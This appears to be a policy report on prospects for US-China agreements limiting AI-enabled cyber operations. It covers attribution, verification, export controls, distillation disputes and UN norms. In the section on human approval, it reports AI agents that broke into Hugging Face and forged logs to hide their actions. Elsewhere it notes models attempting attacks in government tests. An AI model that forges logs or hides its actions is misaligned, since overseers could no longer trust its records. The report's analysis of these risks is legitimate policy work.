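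AI makes definitions somewhat harder to write. An officer can switch an AI agent from copying files to deleting them with one new instruction, so spying could turn into sabotage within seconds. A definition based on particular tools would also quickly become outdated. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) warned that innovation could make an agreement obsolete almost as soon as it was signed. Eight years later, an AI model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network for the first time.

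### A declared cyber weapon stops working

A government can tell its rival how many missiles it has without making any of them less dangerous, but if it describes a hacking method, defenders can block it. The NSA, by most accounts, spent years exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows with a tool known as EternalBlue. The tool became less useful to the NSA once the flaw was disclosed, because Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017 that protected any computer whose owner installed it. A month later, an unidentified group published the tool, making it available to anyone. Many owners still hadn't installed the repair, and in May hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

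Hidden access is just as easily lost. China's Ministry of State Security said it had found risks at the time centre and helped remove them, so any American intruder there presumably lost access.

The United States and China can't begin by exchanging lists of their cyber tools, as nuclear negotiators often do with weapons. They could still promise to leave certain targets alone without revealing any tools.

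AI probably makes secrecy a slightly smaller obstacle to an agreement. An intelligence agency may have been saving some of the flaws that Anthropic and its partners found with Claude Mythos. If defenders will find a flaw within months, an agency gives up less by disclosing it. But the agency can use the same kind of model to find replacements, and it may be tempted to use a flaw before someone repairs it.

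### Contractors and borrowed computers

Enforcing a limit would depend on attributing operations to a government, which is difficult when a ministry can say that a contractor acted alone. The Financial Times described Salt Typhoon, for example, as a network of hackers and their contractors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Trump administration freezes China hacker sanctions to protect truce*.

Hackers also hide behind other people's machines, so an investigator who traces an attack may end up at a family's router. Harbin police alleged that the NSA had bought internet addresses in several countries through front organisations and had anonymously rented servers in Europe and Asia. According to CSIS, CISA and its foreign partners warned in April 2026 that Chinese hackers were now working through large covert networks of common household devices.

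The US government could soon make this problem worse for China. *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026) promises to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives for companies to find and disrupt adversaries' networks. In *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects this to require changes to laws and regulations. If an American company then disabled a server in Shanghai, officials in Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it, paid for it or merely allowed it.

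Attribution is possible, and the American agencies were sure enough about Volt Typhoon to accuse China publicly. But Borghard and Lonergan point out that to enforce an agreement, the government that detects a violation must convince the other parties. In an agreement between only the US and China, the one other party would be the government accused. The best evidence may also come from a spy or a hidden microphone that the accuser doesn't want to reveal.

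AI makes attribution harder. Investigators often recognise a group by human habits, such as its working hours, its favourite tools or mistakes in its code. Two governments that give similar tasks to copies of the same model may leave similar traces. Zhou thought AI had written some of the code in Harbin, but that would not show who had used it.

### Inspectors would have to break in

Borghard and Lonergan, who were researchers at the US Military Academy at West Point, argue that governments can't compare their cyber strength the way they can compare missiles. A program has no fixed number of copies, and its owner can recreate it after destroying it. Many tools also work against only one system, so a country with a thousand of them may be weaker than a country with ten. Skill would be a better measure, but a treaty can't easily limit what people know.

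Inspectors would struggle to verify a limit on offensive cyber operations. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. American inspectors in a Chinese military network would learn its weaknesses, and no government would allow that. During the Cold War, the superpowers could watch each other's missile sites by satellite without entering them. The nearest equivalent would be to hack into the other country's networks to check that it was complying. If the other country noticed, it might think an attack was coming.

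Counting cyber weapons would probably fail even if inspectors had perfect access. According to the American agencies, Volt Typhoon rarely uses malicious software once it is inside a network and relies mainly on stolen passwords and programs that are already there. Inspectors who searched the group's offices might therefore find very little to count.

The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* argues that monitoring nuclear weapons once looked hopeless too. In 1949, American aircraft with radiological sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test. Such sensors became useful for arms control only when negotiators worked out what kind of agreement the sensors could support.

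The comparison is imperfect because an explosion releases material that drifts across borders, while a good intruder tries to leave no trace. But it does suggest looking for violations where evidence is available. An American power company can search its own computers without China's permission, so victims could partly check a ban on breaking into power companies, but not a ban on owning hacking tools.

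AI makes an agreement harder to verify in some ways and easier in others. Counting weapons makes even less sense than it did in 2018, because a model that can hack also writes ordinary software, and its owner can copy it in minutes. But defenders should find it easier to search their own networks, because an agent can examine millions of records that no human team would read. Checking the AI models themselves raises separate problems, which depend on what an agreement would limit.

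### When cheating pays

Even imperfect checks can work if the penalty is large enough. In an invented example, Norland has promised not to hack Sudland's power companies. It would gain 10 units of advantage by breaking the promise and lose 40 if caught. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the average result of cheating is 10 − 40*p*, so Norland gains on average only when that chance is below one in four.

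To catch Norland, Sudland must notice the intrusion and then trace it convincingly enough to justify a penalty. Norland's chance of being caught is the probability that Sudland notices the intrusion multiplied by the probability that it can trace a noticed intrusion that convincingly.

| Invented case | Intrusions noticed | Of those, traced | Chance of being caught | Cost if caught | Average result of cheating |
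|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable attribution | 50% | 100% | 50% | 40 | −10 |
| Poor attribution | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40 | +2 |
| AI improves detection but hides the attacker | 70% | 30% | 21% | 40 | +1.6 |
| Reliable attribution, small penalty | 50% | 100% | 50% | 15 | +2.5 |

Norland should keep its promise if attribution is reliable and cheat if it is poor, even though Sudland detects the same number of intrusions in both cases. In the third case, Sudland's AI tools detect many more intrusions, but Norland's agents are harder to identify, and the two effects nearly cancel out. In the last case, Sudland traces every intrusion it detects, and Norland cheats because it expects a mild punishment, not because of technology.

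The model leaves out several factors. Access to a power grid might be worth far more than 10 on the eve of a war. If it were worth 30, Norland would cheat unless its chance of being caught was above three in four. Poor attribution can also lead Sudland to punish Norland for something a criminal did. If that happens one time in ten, Norland loses 4 on average even when it keeps its promise, which makes cheating relatively more attractive. But Norland may also value the agreement because it restrains Sudland, which gives it a reason not to cheat, since being caught could end the agreement.

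The model also treats a government as a single actor. In practice, an intelligence service gets the benefit, while exporters and diplomats bear most of the penalty.

### Why the United States suspended its sanctions

Small penalties for cyber operations have been an obstacle to an agreement. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US government had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid derailing the trade truce. Reuters relayed the story in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* but could not immediately verify it. The Treasury declined to comment to Axios, and an unnamed US official told Axios only that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". CSIS later treated the pause as fact.

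In 2015 the threat of sanctions before a state visit probably helped persuade Xi to make a promise about hacking. Ten years later the United States had traced a much larger campaign to China but still held back. China had gained leverage, including control over rare earths that American manufacturers need, so punishing it had become riskier for the United States. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that being caught has few consequences while a trade deal is in force.

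Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their actions against China during economic talks, and that Washington could still use indictments, visa restrictions or cyber operations of its own. Those measures may hurt, but they aren't a penalty that China can foresee and would want to avoid. Borghard and Lonergan add that victims may discover a violation years later, when punishment deters less, and that it is hard to choose a fair physical or economic response to damage that exists only on computers. AI has little effect on this obstacle, since a government that won't punish intrusions because of tariffs will hold back whether a human or an AI agent carried them out.

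### What each side expects to need in a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might defend it. In such a war, American ships and aircraft would have to cross the Pacific, and many would depend on Guam's ports, power and water. Delaying them by a few days could matter a great deal to China. That is probably why Volt Typhoon's targets included Guam, and it fits what Wang reportedly said in Geneva. SC Media reported that American officials thought the intrusions were also meant to deter Washington from supporting Taiwan.

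American plans for such a war are secret, but the US government openly values offensive operations. Under its new cyber strategy, published on 6 March 2026, it would use American capabilities for "both offensive and defensive missions" (White House, 2026). Offence appears in the first of the strategy's six parts, on shaping adversaries' behaviour. The strategy cites American hackers' support for the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and for the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, which it says left adversaries "blind and uncomprehending". The government also promises to adopt AI agents to expand both network defence and "disruption".

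CSIS notes that the strategy does not name China as a priority threat. CSIS also notes that American commanders credited cyber and space operations with preparing the way for air strikes in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. It expects Beijing to conclude from this that attacking digital infrastructure is important. If so, each American success makes Chinese officers less willing to give up their own operations. American officers also have little reason to give up a capability that has just worked.

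A ban on pre-positioning that applied only in peacetime would not solve the problem. Attackers may need years to enter a power network, learn how it works and find out what would break it, so officers who expect to use that access in a war have to prepare it in peacetime. The ban would remove much of what they want for the war. Vish (2026) argued in *Cyber Redlines and China*, during the Beijing summit, that the effort to get Chinese hackers out of American infrastructure should begin with the two presidents, though she did not think one meeting could finish it. A summit is a sensible place to start, because only the presidents can overrule their armed forces. But Xi would probably want something in return on Taiwan or on American access to Chinese systems.

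AI could eventually make peacetime access easier to give up, because an army that could enter a power grid within hours of a war starting would have less need to hide there beforehand. An OpenAI model has already broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network within hours. But a promise to give up access would also offer less protection, since the attacker could be back the same day. Neither army is likely to rely on AI for such fast entry yet, because the simulated company had no security team and controlling a real grid's equipment requires knowledge that an attacker may not be able to gain in a few hours.

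### Governments expect one another to spy

Every government outlaws spying against itself, but there is no general international ban on espionage, and officials often speak of spying with professional respect. After hackers took the US government's personnel records, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in June 2015 that one had to salute the Chinese for it and that the Americans would not have hesitated given the same chance. Trump said much the same after meeting Xi in May 2026.

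Any agreement would therefore have to allow most spying, which again raises the problem of telling whether an intruder is a spy or a saboteur. Some espionage also makes the two countries safer. An American official who can read Chinese military messages is less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion, and the same is true of a Chinese official who can read American ones.

Hacking between the two countries has also gone far beyond ordinary spying without causing a disaster. CSIS notes that the intrusions into American infrastructure have not caused outages. Borghard and Lonergan's *Confidence Building Measures* describes a growing debate among scholars about how likely cyber operations are to cause unintended escalation. If the danger is small, the governments have less reason to accept burdensome limits. Hacking has not yet caused a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, which led to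 the first hotline.

AI may make it harder for governments to keep tolerating each other's espionage, though it does not change the custom itself. They have tolerated spying partly because it required skilled people, who were scarce, and so reached a limited number of targets. CSIS says Salt Typhoon may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. Inexpensive AI agents could make intrusions of that size routine and sort the stolen material. They would also create more chances for a spying operation to break something by accident.

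### The voluntary UN norms

The United States and China have both accepted some voluntary, non-binding limits through the United Nations. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including both, agreed on eleven norms for state behavior in cyberspace. The General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus that year, and UN working groups have since reaffirmed them, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The norms describe conduct in peacetime.

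Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that violates international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Volt Typhoon arguably complied, because it damaged nothing. European diplomats describe the norm more broadly, as a rule against targeting critical infrastructure at all, in an EEAS statement on states' use of deniable hackers. On that reading, Volt Typhoon broke the norm, and the NSA's alleged operations in Heilongjiang, the province around Harbin, would have broken it too.

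China restated its own version in July 2026, in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). Its foreign ministry wrote that no country should "sabotage" another's critical infrastructure, and listed energy, transport, water, finance and even the defence industry. "Sabotage" again leaves out an intruder who has gained access but not yet done any damage. The ministry also complained that an unnamed party had openly broken the "taboo on cyber warfare", and warned that AI was lowering the threshold for attacks between countries.

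The two governments disagree more openly about law. Washington has long argued that existing international law, including the law of war, applies to computers, and that countries mainly need to follow it. China wants new rules that keep up with technology. Its diplomats have been wary of applying the law of war because they think this would treat cyberspace as a legitimate battlefield. The American position would protect hospitals in wartime but also make it easier to justify attacks on military networks.

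The two governments also mean different things by sovereignty. American government lawyers have argued since 2016 that entering computers in another country does not automatically break international law, which leaves room for the NSA's work. China has argued that breaking into another country's networks without permission can violate its sovereignty, a rule that Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon would presumably break. In its July paper, China uses "digital sovereignty" more broadly, to include each country's right to choose its own AI technology. It also objects to governments that deliberately cut supply chains, an apparent reference to American export controls. A UN text on sovereignty could therefore draw Washington into an argument about chip exports when it wanted to discuss attacks on power grids.

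The UN talks now have a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. Six expert groups and two open-ended working groups had handled the subject since 2004, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to agree on how the law of war protects civilians and their data, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

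Most governments have not said what they think international law requires in cyberspace. Only 37 had published a position by October, as Khotcholava (2026) notes in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*.

The UN's Global Mechanism makes every decision by consensus, as its chair explained in Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, so either Washington or Beijing can block a rule it dislikes. Most of the forum's work is practical, such as keeping a directory of officials to contact about a cyber incident and discussing how to help poorer countries protect themselves. One working group, led by Australia and Egypt, covers new threats to critical infrastructure, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the working groups'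 first meetings for 7–11 December 2026.

In July, France, Japan and Brazil were among the countries that said AI helps find flaws faster and lets weaker groups carry out attacks. Some delegates also wanted to avoid repeating the UN's other talks on AI. The norm on infrastructure covers only intentional damage, and AI makes this gap more important. If an AI agent on a spying mission shut down a waterworks by mistake, the government that sent it could say it had kept to the norm.

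Some scholars who want progress therefore propose more modest steps than limits on attacks. Borghard and Lonergan recommend confidence-building measures, such as better communication between rivals. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, writing about China's July paper, likewise proposed that the two countries expand their communication channels (Cai (2026), in *Widening scope of digital and AI governance*). Such measures avoid most of the obstacles because they don't require either government to stop doing anything.

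## Does the rivalry over AI rule out an agreement?

AI adds a political obstacle to an agreement because the two governments are competing to have the best models while discussing how to make them safe. China objects to American limits on the sale of advanced chips, and American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models. Neither dispute stopped the talks in 2026, but both limit what negotiators can offer each other. The negotiators also come from economic ministries, which have no hacking operations of their own to restrain.

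### The quarrel over chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the aim is to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts".

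Trump loosened these controls before he tightened them. In December 2025 he signalled that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The next month BIS (2026) stopped refusing licences by default for chips of that class and began judging each application on its merits. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million the two firms had asked to sell. The figures come from a House committee report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

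Few of the H200 chips seem to have reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). CSIS had attributed the lack of deliveries to Chinese restrictions on purchases. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wants to build its own, AsiaOne reported.

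If so, offering chips may win Washington fewer concessions than people on both sides assume. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying a chip that Washington was willing to sell. Beijing would presumably care more about Nvidia's best chips, or the machines to make its own, but those are what Washington least wants to sell.

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in Malaysia over the internet, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies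 from China and other countries under US arms embargoes more than 12 million units of computing power. An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Suppliers also need a licence to ship such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer is American.

The timing of the rule probably had more to do with a scandal at Nvidia than with Xi. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) connects it to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before, over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

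China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Beijing wants export controls on the agenda because easing them is the most valuable thing the United States could offer on AI. Washington keeps them off the agenda for much the same reason. If it eased them in return for a Chinese promise about hacking, it would be giving up licence rules that American officials can at least partly enforce themselves for a promise they would struggle to check.

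The American position would be more convincing if Washington kept chip controls out of every negotiation. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Trump has turned the controls "into a bargaining chip" in wider talks with China. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions. The administration seems willing to hold back technology restrictions to keep trade relations calm, but it has not offered to do so in return for commitments on AI safety.

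### The quarrel over distillation

Developers routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

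The accusations grew during the year. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that Moonshot had targeted a newer model, Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. That figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report.

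In an advisory on 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures about distillation shows how much China's AI industry depends on it. Anthropic can count requests to its own model, but it can't see what Moonshot or Alibaba did with the answers.

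Anthropic also calls distillation a security risk. American developers train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and a copy is unlikely to keep those refusals. Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the British and American tests, which fits this argument. But Moonshot may not have trained the model to refuse, which would have had the same effect whether or not it copied anything.

Chinese replies mostly avoid the figures. DeepSeek denied a similar charge in 2025. It said that its R1 model had not learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, though the web pages it trained on contained some AI-written text. When Washington told its civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry defended the whole industry, saying that Chinese companies offer safe services and obey the laws of the countries where they operate (People's Daily, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions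 on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). A Global Times commentary quoted by Asia Times said that "the United States' panic makes sense" because Chinese models are strong.

The 2015 agreement doesn't settle the matter, because it limited what governments do and most of these accusations are against companies. An answer that a model gives to any paying customer also probably doesn't count as confidential business information.

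Before the September summit, American officials suggested that laboratories in both countries warn each other about attackers. The dispute over distillation undermines this idea most. Anthropic would be sending warnings to companies it accuses of fraud. It would also have to be careful about explaining how it caught a hacker, because the same methods probably help it catch distillers.

### What each side says it wants

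Bessent argues that the United States can hold talks because it is ahead. "The United States remains the leader in AI," he told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, a few days before the New York talks, adding that it was open to discussing shared risks. He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. In November he called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were using. Keeping that lead is compatible with holding talks as long as they don't require American laboratories to slow down.

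Trump said of the AI race in July, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. The Trump administration, which cites the race with China, had no interest in slowing down.

The Chinese government didn't want a slowdown either. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the executives' calls in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Rejecting a general pause is therefore one of the few things Washington and Beijing already agree on.

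Guo was more welcoming about misuse. The day after that reply, he said that China was working, mainly through the United Nations, to prevent the "abuse and misuse" of AI and to keep it from getting out of control (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). Chinese officials see no conflict between offering to work on misuse and objecting to American restrictions. In June, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that major countries should not own AI and that rivalry should not dominate it. She called for a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest*, 2026). On this view, the chip controls are one of the problems that international rules should fix.

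Some Chinese commentators think American interest in safety is a way to hold China back. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, wrote before the September summit that Washington wanted global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage. He predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and a harder American line after the midterm elections in November, Asia Times reported. Both predictions were fairly accurate. The September texts contained no limits on anyone, and the chip rule came thirteen days after the elections. But the Nvidia scandal explains the rule's timing at least as well, and a government that wanted to use safety rules to hold China back would presumably have proposed some, whereas Trump said he didn't want any.

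According to the scholars at Fudan University, American experts at the Council on Foreign Relations have the opposite suspicion, that China joins AI talks to delay technological separation and gain time to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepts that talks can help relations but wants tighter export controls alongside them. By American accounts, the Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva meeting soon turned the discussion to chips, which supports the sceptics' suspicion.

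The 2026 talks support them less. China got no relief from the controls, and it gained no time because American laboratories didn't pause while officials met. China could still learn something useful if the two sides compared their methods for testing models, or if the Americans described unpatched software flaws. That is a reason to be careful about what the talks cover, and perhaps to exclude unpatched flaws altogether.

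Supporters of cooperation point to attackers who threaten both countries. The Fudan scholars describe a moderate American camp that thinks the two countries can work together against terrorists and criminal gangs because both need to, even if they don't trust each other. This argument became stronger in the autumn of 2026, because attackers were using cheap open models and many Chinese organisations run the same software as American ones. It is a good argument for sharing warnings and helping each other's police, but it applies much less to the two governments' hacking of each other, because there each government sees the other as the attacker.

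### How long a lead lasts

People on both sides give very different estimates of the American lead. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips. The Fudan scholars cite a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, on a ranking that draws on users' preferences between chatbots. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months is more relevant to hacking than either.

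A lead of a few months can protect people if companies use it to repair software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. If American companies stay six months ahead, they can repeat this with every new model. Bessent's argument can therefore hold even if China keeps advancing, but only if software makers write repairs and customers install them before the next open-weight model arrives, and the repairs were already falling behind with Mythos.

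The American lead in AI also did little to protect the victims of the autumn attacks, which exploited familiar weaknesses. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's security patch is no safer because a company in California has a better model. The hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude, so the American lead helped them too.

Bessent is right that the American lead in AI is worth having, but it is a weak substitute for an agreement and may make one harder to reach. American officials who expect to stay ahead have little reason to accept limits, and Chinese officials who expect to catch up may hope for better terms later.

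### Restrictions and talks at the same time

If American restrictions made talks on AI impossible, 2026 should have shown it.

| American move, 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| July: Kratsios accuses Moonshot of copying Claude | Preparations for the September talks continue |
| 8 September: agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | Ministers discuss AI in New York on 20 September |
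| October: civilian agencies told to stop using Chinese AI | Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng hold a video call on 6 November |
| 16 November: new rule on renting chips abroad | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on 19 November |

China protested but continued to engage with the United States. The day after its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reported he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two countries can therefore compete over AI and negotiate at the same time, as McGuire recommends.

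The restrictions may still have hurt the talks. The chip rule may help explain why the AI exchange promised for November had produced no published result by early December, though officials may simply have been slow. Washington had also held back some of the measures that Beijing would have minded most, such as blacklisting DeepSeek, and nobody knows whether the talks would survive such a step.

The restrictions probably harm the content of the talks more than their scheduling. A Chinese official can attend a meeting days after the United States issues a new chip rule, but will find it harder to persuade colleagues at home to share anything sensitive with the United States.

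### Promises about models that anyone can download

Open-weight models undermine some agreements but have little effect on others. They undermine the idea Bessent raised after the Beijing summit, a protocol to keep powerful models away from private groups, because no government can control who uses a model once its weights are public.

The Chinese government could still act before a model's weights are published. In July its officials were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. They are unlikely to have settled on a general ban, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. China also has commercial reasons not to impose one, since its companies win users abroad by offering free models.

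A government can promise to restrain its own hackers even if it can't control how others use AI. If Xi Jinping told the Ministry of State Security to stay out of American water utilities, the ministry would have to obey whether or not a gang in a third country was running Kimi, a Chinese AI model. The gang's attacks would make the promise less valuable to Americans, and harder to check, because the ministry could pass off its own work as the gang's. But the promise would still have some value, and the 2015 agreement didn't restrain independent hackers either.

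The spread of these models may even give the two governments more to cooperate on. If criminals can run a Chinese model on American computers, or an American model on Chinese computers, the police in each country will need the other's help more often.

### Negotiators without hackers

Bessent and Greer lead for the United States because they are already "the point guys on China", as a senior official told Curi and Caputo, who also report that companies running critical infrastructure trust Bessent. This arrangement oddly places AI in a trade negotiation from which Washington excludes the AI trade issue that China cares about most.

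Bessent controls much of what China wants or fears. The Treasury can impose the hacking sanctions that Obama created in 2015. His department was also involved in the November chip rule, which BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

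That rule also exposed a division in Washington. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Bessent complained publicly in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed, though he later played down the differences. Chinese officials who see one department rushing to approve sales while another drafts new limits have reason to wonder how long any American promise on technology would last.

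Bessent and He Lifeng can promise little about hacking because neither commands his country's hackers. They can reasonably negotiate warnings about AI models that get out of control, protection for banks, or a comparison of testing methods. To negotiate limits on cyber operations, each would have to persuade agencies that have more authority over the subject than he does and would rather keep their access to the other country's networks.

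In 2015 Xi dealt with this problem by sending Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw the police and security services. The two presidents could similarly add intelligence and military officers to the AI dialogue, or give hacking a separate channel. Economic officials would still be useful there, because they control the sanctions that would punish a broken promise. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced such a step.

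## Which narrower agreements have been proposed, and could they be checked?

A general limit on hacking looks remote, but officials and scholars have suggested smaller agreements. Two days before Xi's White House visit in September 2026, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on its worst risks. Six ideas come up most often:

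1. a ban on attacking certain systems, such as hospitals or the networks that control nuclear weapons
2. a human decision before any disruptive cyber operation
3. joint action against criminals who use AI
4. warnings about attackers between American and Chinese AI laboratories
5. an exchange of methods for testing how well models can hack
6. common rules for securing or releasing the most capable models

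The ban on attacks and the requirement for a human decision would restrain the two governments' own hackers. The other four proposals are easier to agree on because they mostly concern companies and criminals.

### Leaving hospitals and nuclear command alone

American and Chinese negotiators have discussed a ban like this before. In September 2015, shortly before Obama and Xi promised not to steal business secrets, the New York Times reported that officials were working on a peacetime promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure, including power grids (as relayed in *US and China reportedly working on an arms accord to limit cyber attacks*). The published agreement left that promise out, and the nearest substitute is the UN's voluntary norm on infrastructure. Some arms-control scholars would also protect nuclear command systems, the computers and communication lines that carry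 a leader's orders about nuclear weapons. The 2024 Lima statement keeps a person in charge of those orders but does not prohibit either country from hacking the systems that carry them.

The United States and China would give up little by agreeing not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals, because hospitals hold few state secrets and disabling one would bring more outrage than advantage. Agreeing to spare power grids would be harder, since both armed forces may want access to them in a war over Taiwan. If the two countries agreed to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems, each would lose some intelligence about whether the other was preparing to launch. But a government that finds an intruder in those systems can't tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or getting ready to block an order. In a crisis, it might use its weapons before it lost control of them.

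Victims would do most of the checking by searching their own networks. A clinic with one technician could miss an intruder for months. Criminals also attack hospitals so often that an American hospital whose files had been locked would rarely have reason to suspect China. Few criminals could get into a nuclear network, so an intrusion there would point to a state. But the victim would be very reluctant to admit the intrusion, and sharing the evidence might reveal how the network works.

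Careless drafting could make the ban worthless. If it forbids only damage, intruders can stay in a hospital's network for years without breaking the ban. If it forbids entry, negotiators have to decide whether it covers military hospitals, or an insurer that pays hospital bills. They would also have to protect types of system rather than particular network addresses, because a list of addresses would show other hackers where to look. For nuclear command, the hardest problem is that some military satellites and communication lines carry both nuclear and conventional orders, and officers will want to block the enemy's conventional orders in a conventional war.

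### A human decision before disruption

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is the closest thing to an official proposal, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the principle of human control would work. Teng, an adviser to the George H. W. Bush Foundation for US-China Relations, had already called on both governments to keep people responsible for life-and-death decisions, China Daily reported in June. A version of the principle for hacking could require a named officer to approve each disruptive operation after seeing its target and likely effects.

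Both militaries would act somewhat more slowly and lose the option of automatic retaliation. Most commanders would probably accept that, since they don't want software to start a conflict without their approval.

Outsiders would have almost no way to notice a breach, because an attack looks the same to its victim whether or not an officer approved it. A government could show its records, but it could also write them afterwards. Logs from the AI system might be no more reliable. OpenAI and outside researchers found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their actions by forging logs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the prospects for checking rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still limited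 after five years of serious effort.

Cryptographic commitments offer a partial remedy. A commitment is a short string, calculated from a document, that reveals nothing about the document but can later prove that nobody has changed it. A government could publish a commitment for each signed approval before the operation began, and reveal the approval if the victim complained. This would only help with operations that the government was willing to admit, because revealing the approval would mean confessing to the attack.

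Even perfect records wouldn't show that anyone had thought about the decision. An officer could approve two hundred operations in one morning, with little thought about each, and still follow the rule.

### Joint action against criminals

Cooperation against malicious uses of AI has more public support from both sides than any other proposal on the list. During the Beijing summit, Bessent said that the two governments were negotiating protocols to prevent the misuse of AI in cyberattacks without stifling innovation, according to the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an automated news summary. Teng wants both governments to share information about malicious uses of AI, from deepfakes to threats against hospitals and power grids. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against online fraud could go deeper.

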